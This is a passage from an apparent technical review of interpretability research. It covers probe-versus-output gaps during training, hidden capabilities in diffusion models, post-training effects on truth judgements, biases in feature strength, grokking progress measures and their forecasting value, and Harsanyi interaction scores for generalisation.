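A simpler explanation in some cases may be that the block contributes little to the prediction, so almost any replacement for its output would leave the prediction unchanged. Each block adds its output to a running total that also carries information past it from earlier layers. In ModernCamemBERT, the masks chosen for predictions typically kept 0.8% of the budget and had a reconstruction error of 1.000. In 31% of cases, no component had a mask value above one half. These results suggest that the block was hardly needed, which is different from a few of its components being sufficient. Replacing the block's output with its average would show how much the kept components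 add.

The comparison between 6.6% and 73.0% also depends on the penalty of 0.001, the only setting tried. The smaller masks changed the predictions about twice as much, and in 93% of matched comparisons one mask was smaller while the other was more faithful, so we can't tell how many components a mask would need to match the faithfulness of the larger ones. The penalty also isn't adjusted for the scale of each loss. Dropping every component raises the reconstruction error to about 1, but it may raise the KL divergence by much less. If so, the same penalty removes more components when masks are chosen for predictions. The penalty isn't adjusted for the size of the budget either, which may partly explain why the share of components kept ranged from 0.6% in OLMo-1B to 46.6% in the smallest Pythia. In every model, though, the masks chosen for predictions were smaller than those chosen for reconstruction.

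In the study's Pythia models, the share of the budget kept by the prediction masks rose by 25 to 32 percentage points between the first and last checkpoints compared, and the damage to the predictions at least doubled, so the late checkpoints seem to rely on more of each block's output. In the other four models, the share changed by at most three points. The study does not show when any component became sufficient, because it set no threshold for sufficiency and did not follow individual components between checkpoints. The first Pythia checkpoint compared was step 1,000 for the two smaller models and step 10,000 for the largest, which is too late to show how the network first starts to use a concept.

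### Readable before the output shows it

He et al. studied that earlier period. They call information "available" when a linear probe can decode it from the last activation, and "natively expressed" when the model's own readout scores the right answer above a wrong one. The table compares the two in Pythia. Chance is 0.5 throughout.

| Task and model | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Output, step 512 | Output, step 2,000 | Output, end of training |
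|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement ("The keys to the cabinet"), 6.9B | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement with more varied nouns and verbs, 6.9B | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Agreement across a clause ("The author that admires the senators"), 1B | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| "Herself" or "himself", 6.9B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

At step 512, when a probe could already read the subject's number, the model's output accuracy was still at chance or worse on all three agreement tasks. The gap was brief for the first two tasks, where output accuracy had risen by step 1,000, the next checkpoint compared. There was no such gap for the reflexive pronouns, and by step 2,000 the output was slightly more accurate than the probe. So a concept doesn't always become readable by a probe well before the model uses it in its output.

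A word's score can change because the activation h changes, because the readout's weights w change, or both:

change in score = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

To separate these causes, He and colleagues scored the activations from one checkpoint with the readout from another. For simple agreement in Pythia-6.9B at step 512, the best readout from any intermediate checkpoint scored only 0.49, which suggests the activations also had to change before the model could express the subject's number. In Pythia-1B at step 1,000, the finished model's readout raised accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925. But when the researchers rotated that readout to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 0.566, so the improvement depends on how the two readouts are oriented.

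For general next-word prediction, the early readout clearly lagged behind the activations. Applying the readout from step 1,000 to activations from step 256 lowered the loss by 1.50, averaged over Wikipedia text in nine languages. Most of the gain came from languages that were rare in Pythia's training data. The same readout raised the loss by 0.73 on English, which made up 2.3% of the test text. The readout from step 512 lowered the English loss, but only by 0.05.

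He and colleagues provide firmer evidence that the readout affects when a model starts to use what it represents. They trained models with 31 million parameters from the same starting weights on the same text, changing only the readout's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves its weights. They then compared each model's accuracy at predicting how common the next token would be with the accuracy of a probe for the same property. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but only by step 2,048 at a quarter of it. Judged by its output, the model with the slow readout would therefore seem to gain this ability later, even though the models ended up about equally good, with final losses that differed by at most 0.06. Each setting had only one run. The effect may also be weaker in larger models, because the readout held about 42% of the parameters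 in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

A probe can learn to work out an answer that the network itself hasn't learned, so a gap between probe and output doesn't always mean that the network has learned something it can't yet express. In one task, the model must name who receives an object: "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to". In Pythia-6.9B, the probe for the answer scored 0.928 before the network had any training. As with parts of speech in ELMo, a trained probe could work out the answer from an untrained network, so most of the early gap was there before the model had learned anything.

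The same problem affects a gap that lasted until the end of training. When Pythia-6.9B had to name the greater of two numbers, the probe finished at 1.00 and the output at 0.63. But the probe had already scored 0.86 at step 0, probably by learning a value for each number from its token, so its final score doesn't show that the model compares the numbers. Choosing between two words is also easier than writing the right one. For agreement across a clause like the one in the table, the fully trained 6.9B model scored the correct verb above the incorrect one 75% of the time, but the correct verb was never its top prediction.

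### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

A network can also fail to use information because the input does not activate it properly. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to draw circles from a description of their colour and size. The training images showed large red, large blue and small red circles. The models were then tested on drawing a small blue circle, a combination of familiar properties that was absent from the training images.

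At each checkpoint, a classifier judged the colour and size of the images that the model drew. Plotting accuracy on colour against accuracy on size traces the model's path through what the study calls concept space. Models typically began by drawing something close to one of the training classes, such as a large blue circle, and then turned sharply towards the right combination. They learned each property faster when its two values differed more.

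Park and colleagues tried two other ways to get a small blue circle at the turn. They either added or subtracted the directions for the concepts inside the network, or made the colour in the description bluer than the blue in training. Both methods worked consistently across five training runs from about step 6,000. With ordinary descriptions, some runs succeeded after about step 8,000 and others never did.

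The interventions failed at earlier checkpoints, so they did not simply put the answer into the network. The researchers also took the module that processes the description from a finished model that could follow ordinary descriptions, and put it into checkpoints from earlier in training. These could then draw the small blue circle from about the same step at which the other methods began to work. Training after that step therefore seems to have mainly improved the connection between the description and an ability the rest of the network already had.

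In a test on photographs of faces, the combination missing from the training data was a woman wearing a hat. Ordinary prompts had not produced it after 2 million training steps, but interventions began to produce it at around step 500,000. A behavioural test can therefore miss an ability for most of training. Park and colleagues distinguish this delay from grokking, partly because their test combination lies outside the training distribution. Most of their evidence comes from very simple images, and an intervention shows what a network can do, not what it will do in normal use.

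### How post-training changes the answers

Some gaps between what a network represents and what it uses last through all of pretraining. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant, usually by supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues and then training on preferences or rewards. One test used 748 pairs of true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The models had to answer "True" or "False", and probes read each statement's truth value from the activation at the end of the prompt.

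Laubrock scored both with d′, which comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

The function z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A d′ of 0 is chance, a negative value means the answers usually rank the statements in the wrong order, and the highest possible value with 748 pairs is 4.54. The score uses the relative probabilities of the two answers, so a model that always answers "False" can still score well if it gives "False" a lower relative probability for true statements than for false ones.

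| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after supervised fine-tuning | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | Not released | 4.54 |

The probe was perfect in all four models, but the answers were weak in OLMo 2 (a score of 0.80, or an AUROC of about 0.71), inverted in Apertus (−0.88, or about 0.27) and perfect in the other two. Fine-tuning corrected the answers in OLMo 2 and Apertus, though it made OLMo 3 slightly worse. Two Gemma 3 models also improved, but their base versions rarely used either answer word.

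A cross-context test shows that fine-tuning changed the representation as well as teaching the models to read it. Laubrock trained probes on affirmative statements and applied them to the negated ones. In the base models, the probes scored −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus, so they were probably detecting whether the city and country go together. After fine-tuning, the scores were 0.69 and 3.05. The truth encoding had begun to generalise to negated statements, which the original probes could not show because their scores were already at the ceiling.

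Copying activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model showed where the improvement occurred. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations for the words of the statement, at layer 12 of 32, transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same procedure transferred at most 23% at any layer. From about the middle of the network onwards, copying the activations for the tokens after the statement transferred the improvement in both models. Fine-tuning had therefore changed both how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement and how it produces an answer, while in Apertus it had mostly changed the processing after the statement.

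Post-training made the models worse at another kind of judgement, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Their d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and by 0.34 on average. Probes could separate the two kinds of text, with a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages, but a classifier that used only the words scored 1.73. A probe trained on newspaper articles usually ranked chat messages the wrong way round. The models encoded cues that happened to identify AI writing in each collection, so they may have had no general concept of authorship to use in their answers.

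Laubrock then fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news articles. The model's answers reached a d′ of 4.28 on similar articles, 2.18 on articles from a local newspaper and 1.39 on textbook summaries. On chat messages, which AI writing does not mark with the same cues as news, d′ fell to −0.58. With random labels, all four scores stayed between −0.21 and 0.13. A little training was enough to connect the available cues to the answer, but the new ability generalised only to texts where those cues still applied.

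### Strong signals and important ones

The strength of a signal in a network's activations may not show how much the network uses it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training small networks to output two features separately, one easy and one hard. Each network took 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the networks computed both features perfectly on new combinations of inputs.

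The researchers measured each feature's strength by predicting the activations from the feature's value, the reverse of what a probe does, and calculating the share of the variation that this explained. In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained far more of the variation than the hard one. The variation it explained also kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, especially while they were learning the hard feature. Someone tracking the easy feature by its strength would therefore have seen the concept still developing after performance on it had stopped changing.

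A large difference in strength need not affect the output, because the readout can compensate for it. Suppose an activation has two entries, ±4 for the easy feature and ±1 for the hard one. The easy feature then accounts for 16/17, or 94%, of the variation. If the readout multiplies the first entry by 1 and the second by 4, both answers get a score of ±4. Removing either entry completely destroys the answer that depends on it, despite their difference in size.

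Lampinen and colleagues checked that their trained networks used both features. Moving the activations along either feature's direction could reverse the corresponding answer on every input, and it affected the other answer only when the move was very large. Reversing the hard feature's answer took a smaller move, as expected from the toy example.

The order of learning explains part of the difference in strength, since teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not remove it. Features present in 10% of the training examples were also weaker than equally difficult features present in half of them. In one type of image network, however, shape explained more variation than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some combinations of training settings also gave the hard feature a slight advantage. The bias therefore varies too much to correct with a fixed adjustment.

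In the concept-mask study, Bernas and colleagues found that small changes to components with more energy (a larger average squared size) tended to affect the loss more, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.96. But their score for this effect scales with the component's size, so part of the correlation comes from how the score is defined.

Methods that look for the strongest signals can miss a feature entirely. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions along which a network's activations varied most, accuracy was still perfect on the easy answer but at chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders have a similar bias because their training penalises squared error. In the toy example, leaving out the easy feature adds 16 to the squared error, compared with 1 for the hard feature, so a dictionary with limited room would omit the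 hard feature first, even though the network depends equally on both.

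## Can internal measures reveal generalisation before test scores do?

In some small networks, test accuracy stays near chance for thousands of passes through the training data and then climbs almost to 100%. Power and colleagues reported this delayed rise in 2022 and called it grokking. Before the rise, test accuracy doesn't show that the network will generalise, so any early sign has to come from measurements inside the network.

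Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied grokking in addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step and so favours solutions with small weights. The network soon got every training sum right, but it did badly on the test sums until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Its test accuracy then rose to nearly 100%.

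### Addition as rotation

By examining the finished network's weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds. It places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles:

1. Turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the frequency k is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
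2. Combine these values to get the position of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. Score every possible answer c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

For example, when adding 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, each number is 72 degrees further round the circle than the last, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. These angles add up to 504 degrees, which is a full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2. In step 3, the answer 2 scores 1, the answers 1 and 3 each score 0.31, and the answers 0 and 4 each score −0.81.

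With 113 numbers, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong one, which scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the scores across frequencies rules it out. Ablations supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%.

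### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues then applied these ablations to earlier checkpoints, which gave them two progress measures (quantities that change gradually before the network's behaviour changes). To compute each measure, they first wrote the output scores as a sum of waves in a and b.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the waves for the five key frequencies and a constant remain. It falls as the general algorithm starts to work by itself.
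- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums when only the key frequencies are missing. It rises as the network comes to rely on the general algorithm for sums it had memorised.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays low | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
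| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The "circuit", the part of the network that carries out the rotation algorithm, formed over about 8,000 epochs in which the test loss hardly moved. To see how this can happen, suppose that on an unfamiliar sum the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 2 points, while what remains of the memorised solution adds errors of up to 5 points. The network will often answer wrongly until those errors shrink. According to Nanda and colleagues, weight decay shrinks them because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does.

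### The hindsight objection

Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive a progress measure from a finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss, for example, requires knowing which five of the 56 possible frequencies matter, and Nanda and colleagues learned this from the trained network. Someone watching the run at epoch 5,000 would not have known which frequencies to keep, or even that waves were a useful description of the mechanism.

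The same study also uses the Gini coefficient, which measures how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies. It relies less on hindsight because it doesn't require specifying which frequencies matter. It rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already falling. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't predict when the jump in test performance will come.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, add that such measures describe properties of the weights once weight decay has shrunk them, but don't prove that the weights must have those properties for the penalty on large weights to reach a local minimum. Their own measure is the average distance between the lists of numbers e that the network assigns to neighbouring inputs:

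MED = (1/p) · Σ |e(i + 1) − e(i)|, summed over i from 0 to p − 1

Here p is the modulus, and e(p) means e(0). This measure requires no frequencies and is much easier to compute, but it changes almost exactly in step with the test loss, so it gives little advance warning of generalisation.

### Measures that need no known algorithm

A more general approach comes from Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*. They split the network into two parts:

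f(x) = W φ(x)

φ(x) is the network's final activation for input x, and the matrix W is its readout. They propose that both parts learn throughout training but at different speeds. The readout quickly adapts to the training examples, while the representation φ slowly becomes good enough to support general answers. To track the two parts, they use measures that require only the correct label for each input.

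The **critical dimension** measures how easily two classes can be told apart from a network's activations. It is roughly the smallest n for which a straight boundary still separates the classes at least half the time after their activations are projected onto n random directions. A low value means that the distinction is present in many directions, so even a poorly chosen readout can detect it.

The critical dimension measures something different from an ordinary probe's accuracy. Suppose two classes have average activations of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first entry. The best probe reads only the first entry and is 97.7% accurate, however much the second entry varies. A readout that weights both entries equally is 97.5% accurate if the second entry has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 58% accurate if the standard deviation is 5. The critical dimension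 would reflect this difference.

The **gap between probe and model** is the difference in accuracy between the network and a new linear probe fitted to the network's representation, φ(x), on the same training examples. If the probe does better on the test examples, the representation supports better answers than the network's own readout gives.

**Kernel–label alignment** compares two tables. In the two-class case, K lists the dot product of every pair of activations, and Y contains 1 for pairs from the same class and −1 for the others:

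alignment = Σ K_ij Y_ij / (|K| |Y|)

Suppose two examples of one class have activations (1, 0) and two of the other have (−1, 0). The similarities between activations then match those between labels, and the alignment is 1. If the second entries are instead 3 and −3 within each class, the alignment drops to 0.11, although the first entry still separates the classes perfectly. Under simplifying assumptions, such as a fixed representation, the alignment reflects how fast a new readout would start to learn. Chou and colleagues computed it separately on training and test inputs. When it is much higher on training inputs, updates to the readout favour those examples.

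They applied these measures to three tasks, using a transformer and a simpler network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) for each:

- modular addition, again with 113 numbers
- permutation composition, which means working out the result of applying one reordering of five objects after another
- sparse parity, in which the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of three particular inputs, out of 40, are switched on

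In all six combinations of task and network, the critical dimension was already falling before test accuracy began to rise. Between 20% and 80% of the total fall on training inputs came before that point, compared with 5% to 50% on test inputs. The alignment gap was typically largest after the network had fitted its training data but before it began to generalise, and then shrank. The gap was much smaller in control runs whose settings prevented grokking. These results count against the theory that the representation stays almost fixed until grokking begins.

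These results answer only part of the hindsight objection. Researchers can compute the critical dimension during training without knowing the algorithm. But the percentages depend on the total fall, which is known only at the end, and no value of the critical dimension indicates when test accuracy will rise. At the low end of the range, only 5% of the fall on test inputs came before test accuracy began to rise, which would give very little warning. The evidence is also limited in places. Each combination had three runs, and the sparse-parity transformer clearly grokked in only one of them.

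### A case of spurious grokking

An earlier study reported grokking in networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. The researchers produced it by training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images and starting with unusually large weights. Chou and colleagues repeated the experiment with starting weights six times their normal size. Test accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but only to about 80%, whereas a conventional classifier can reach nearly 98% on MNIST.

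Before the rise, the probe's accuracy was falling and the critical dimension was increasing, so the representation was getting worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, a sign that the readout had overfitted. Chou and colleagues call this grokking spurious because the delay came from a deteriorating representation and a badly fitted readout, whereas in the algorithmic tasks the representation was improving all along.

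The delay on MNIST also disappeared with normal starting weights and 10,000 images. This is limited evidence that MNIST differs from the algorithmic tasks, because the control changed two things at once and different settings removed grokking from those tasks too. The direction in which the representation was changing is a better reason to treat MNIST differently.

### Features that form while the loss is flat

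Grokking networks fit their training data before they generalise. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, instead studied transformers that saw each example at most once, so training and test performance were both poor at first. On tasks such as adding binary numbers, the loss barely changed for a long time and then dropped abruptly.

Naidu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute, and compared these probes with probes on an untrained network. When adding numbers, for example, one intermediate result is the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when a column's total is too large for one digit. The probes detected several of these results, which the researchers call quiet features, while the loss was still flat.

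Binary addition shows why test scores could stay flat while a network learns part of the solution. Each digit of the answer depends on three bits, the two input bits in that column and the carry, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If the network has the carry and only one input bit, the digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The loss for that digit stays at 0.69, the loss from giving 0 and 1 equal probability, until the network has all three bits.

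To check whether the features mattered, the study removed them from the activations and measured the test loss.

| Task | Feature removed | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.000 | 0.789 | 0.000 |
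| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list | Whether the previous number is negative | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Breadth-first search (exploring a graph outwards from one point) | Points waiting for a visit | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

Most of the removals did much more damage than removing a random direction, though removing one feature had no effect on 16-bit addition or on multiplication. The low losses before the removals show that these networks had already learned their tasks, so the results are evidence that trained networks use the features, but not that networks used them while the loss was flat. Many quiet features became harder to read after the loss dropped, which could mean that the networks replaced them with other representations.

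### Testing the measures on a checkerboard

In modular addition, restricted loss began to fall thousands of epochs before the jump. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tests whether earlier measures give similar warning on a different task. Lin and Wang trained an MLP to judge whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity, meaning both are odd or both are even. On a 48 × 48 grid of all possible pairs, the correct answers form a checkerboard.

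This makes it easy to define restricted loss. Arrange the network's output scores on the same grid, subtract their average, and measure how strongly they match the checkerboard pattern:

R(i, j) = (−1)^(i + j) / 48

Restricted loss is the test loss when only the average and the checkerboard pattern remain. Excluded loss is the training loss with that pattern removed. Lin and Wang also tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values, and how much of the variation in the last hidden layer followed the checkerboard.

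None of these measures gave useful warning of generalisation in the four runs Lin and Wang examined. Restricted loss stayed near chance for almost all of the thousands of epochs before the network generalised, and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did. Lin and Wang measured every 25 epochs, so the warning amounted to about two measurements. Excluded loss rose only around the time the network generalised. The weights moved early and then stayed at about the same distance from their starting point. The checkerboard pattern in the hidden layer appeared only as the test loss fell.

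This test should have been easier because the measures used the correct rule, known only in hindsight, from the start. Even so, one rule-based measure signalled generalisation long before test scores did on one task, but only just before them on another. Lin and Wang did not try the critical dimension, so their work does not show whether a more general measure would have done better.

The choice of runs may matter too. Of 1,000 initial runs on this task, 177 reached 95% test accuracy, and only 105 of those had a long wait followed by a fast rise. The analysis concentrated on such clear cases, which may show the least visible progress beforehand. Four runs are also few for a phenomenon this variable. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes three effects that appeared in single runs but disappeared in repeat experiments with more random seeds. In one of them, graphics processors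 had seemed to suppress grokking.

### Early movement, forecasts and causes

An internal measure can change before test accuracy does without predicting generalisation or tracking its cause. For example, the number of training steps rises smoothly before every case of grokking, but it doesn't help predict when grokking will happen. A useful forecasting measure must let researchers estimate when the change will come and identify runs where it never will. To track a cause, a measure must follow something that would alter the outcome if researchers changed it.

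Training settings predict much of the timing of generalisation. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) repeated ten grokking set-ups with five random seeds each and found that the time to grok typically varied by only 8% within a set-up. A formula based on the training settings was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6 for settings left out of the fit. An internal measure is worth computing only if it improves on such predictions.

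The most complete test of forecasting is in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), which studies induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has started to repeat. Earlier research had shown that transformers first develop a previous-token head, a component that attends from each token to the one before it. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, using the same settings but different random seeds, and raised an alarm when this component's score passed 0.10.

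Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms went off in nearly the same order as the runs acquired it (rank correlation 0.977), with a median warning of 975 steps. An alarm based on the training loss had the same correlation but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it was mostly detecting the change as it happened. Forecast windows 300 steps wide contained the step at which induction appeared in all 15 held-out runs, whereas guessing the midpoint of the range for every run could have been wrong by up to 875 steps.

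Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new set-ups. It was right in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the alarm and induction. A revised rule, which multiplies the time of the alarm by about 1.19, held across 80 runs and passed another test on five new runs.

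These forecasts depend on knowledge of a mechanism, but researchers gained that knowledge from earlier networks, before the new runs began. In practice, this answers the hindsight objection only for abilities whose mechanisms researchers already understand.

The alarm can go off falsely when the component forms for reasons other than induction. Howe trained networks on text without repetition, where induction was no use, and the alarm didn't go off in any of the ten runs. In another artificial language, looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, so the component formed in ten runs that couldn't learn induction, and the alarm went off in all of them. Also requiring an early sign of copying in the network's output removed the false alarms, but this more reliable rule no longer used only internal measures.

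Other measures have similar problems. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) studies an entropy that falls as a network concentrates on fewer directions. This entropy explained about 54% of the variation in when grokking began, but in an MLP it fell well below the supposed threshold and grokking did not follow. *ILDR* (2026) reports that the overall size of the weights usually changes only during or after grokking, and that spectral measures of the weights tend to give little warning.

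Excluded loss provides some causal evidence because it is measured after an ablation at each checkpoint. If removing the key frequencies at epoch 5,000 makes the network's answers to training sums worse, the network is already using those frequencies. Finding out what determines when grokking happens requires intervening during training instead.

Lin and Wang raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs and then restored it. Early in the wait before generalisation, these temporary changes had no consistent effect. Later, stronger weight decay reliably brought generalisation forward, and weaker weight decay delayed it. On the checkerboard task, this pattern was present about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, although the ordinary measures showed no sign of it. The pattern reveals a change in the network during the wait, but it can't serve as a live warning because researchers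 have to train each altered copy until it generalises to see the effect.

Weight decay may not be the cause of grokking in every network. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation, but Chou and colleagues cite another study in which networks grokked on modular addition without weight decay, while the networks' weights were growing.

### From small tasks to language models

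Small algorithmic tasks have a single correct rule, a clear moment of success and so few inputs that researchers can test every one. Language models learn many skills at once and train on most of their pretraining text only about once, which gives them less opportunity for the long period of memorisation that precedes grokking. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reported that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed.

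Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They reported "local" grokking, in which the loss on a group of training texts levelled off and accuracy on related test questions rose later, but they found no single moment at which the model generalised. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the routes that different texts took through the experts became more alike, and this similarity correlated with benchmark scores.

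The sudden rises in accuracy are partly a result of the method. Li and colleagues concentrated on questions that the model eventually answered correctly and consistently, and grouped them by when this began, so accuracy within each group has to jump at that point. The delays could still be real, but the shape of the curves is weak evidence of grokking. Their definition of a memorised text also compares its loss with the loss at the final checkpoint, so it could not be used during training without changes.

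The quiet-feature experiments resemble pretraining more closely than grokking does, because the networks saw each example at most once. Howe also found the early sign in public checkpoints of real language models. After about 1 billion tokens of training, the Pythia models had clearly begun to form the previous-token component but could barely copy repeated sequences. They could copy them by the next checkpoint examined, at about 2.1 billion tokens. In OLMo 2, the component was present at 1 billion tokens and the ability was still absent, but the next checkpoint came at 21 billion, so how long the component preceded the ability is very uncertain. The ability may also not last, since the smallest Pythia model later lost part of it.

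In these language model checkpoints, an internal measure changes before test scores do, but the checkpoints can't be used to test whether it predicts when an individual run will gain the ability. The five Pythia models Howe examined all gained it at about the same number of tokens, so someone who had watched one could have predicted the other four without looking at their activations. A proper test would need many runs of the same model with different seeds, as Howe had for the small transformers.

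## Can each learned input pattern be scored for how well it generalises?

Progress measures such as restricted loss give one number for a whole network, so they can't show which learned patterns will carry over to new inputs. Researchers led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University try to score each pattern separately. They treat a concept as the joint effect of several parts of an input, such as the words of a phrase, or the image patches that show a dog's nose, tongue and cheek. They usually compute the score from the network's outputs as they hide parts of the input, so it complements measures based on activations.

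### Interactions between parts

Let v(T) be the network's output when only the parts in the set T are visible. The programme usually takes the log odds of the right answer, log(p / (1 − p)), as the output. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, measure the joint effect of the parts in a set S with the Harsanyi interaction, a formula from game theory:

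I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all T within S

Here |S| is the number of parts in S, which they call the order of the interaction. Suppose an input has two parts, a and b, with these outputs:

| Visible parts | None | a | b | a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output v | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The interaction between a and b is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. a and b each add 1 alone, and the remaining 3 appears only when both are visible.

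The interactions among the visible parts add up to the network's output, here 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. This is true of any function because the formula only rearranges the outputs, so an exact match is no evidence that the network works this way. Better evidence comes from how few interactions matter. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) divided inputs to image and language models into ten parts, which gives about 2,000 possible interactions. On average, between 10 and 79 of these had a noticeable effect, depending on the model. The 100 strongest reproduced the outputs for all 1,024 ways of hiding parts with an r² of about 0.997.

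The count of 2,000 includes OR interactions, which take effect when at least one part is visible. For example, either "disappointing" or "uninspiring" is enough to make a film review negative. With both AND and OR interactions allowed, the same outputs can have several decompositions. The researchers choose the one with the smallest total size, but there can be ties. The outputs in the table also fit an OR interaction of 1 and an AND interaction of 4, which have the same total size of 5, so the joint effect of a and b can be either 3 or 4.

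### Does the pattern appear in new data?

Zhou and colleagues' test compares training and test examples of the same category. For each set of parts, they average the interaction over the training examples and again over the test examples. They then compute the Jaccard similarity between the two lists of averages, which for positive effects is

similarity = Σ min(train, test) / Σ max(train, test)

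If two interactions have average effects of 3 and 1 on training examples but 2 and 0 on test examples, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Negative effects go into separate entries, so effects with opposite signs do not count as similar.

Similarity fell as order rose in small networks trained on census records and TV news data, and in three image networks trained on handwritten digits. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) reports the same trend.

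Zhou and colleagues explain it by sensitivity to noise. An interaction between k parts behaves roughly like a product of k numbers. If the numbers are independent, each with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.1, their product has a variance of 1.1^k − 1, which is 0.1 for one part, 0.61 for five and 1.59 for ten.

Some of the trend could also come from the measurement. An interaction of order k combines 2^k outputs, so small irrelevant changes in those outputs add up. If these changes are independent, the variance of the error doubles with each extra part. High-order interactions would then look less similar between training and test data even if they generalised as well as low-order ones.

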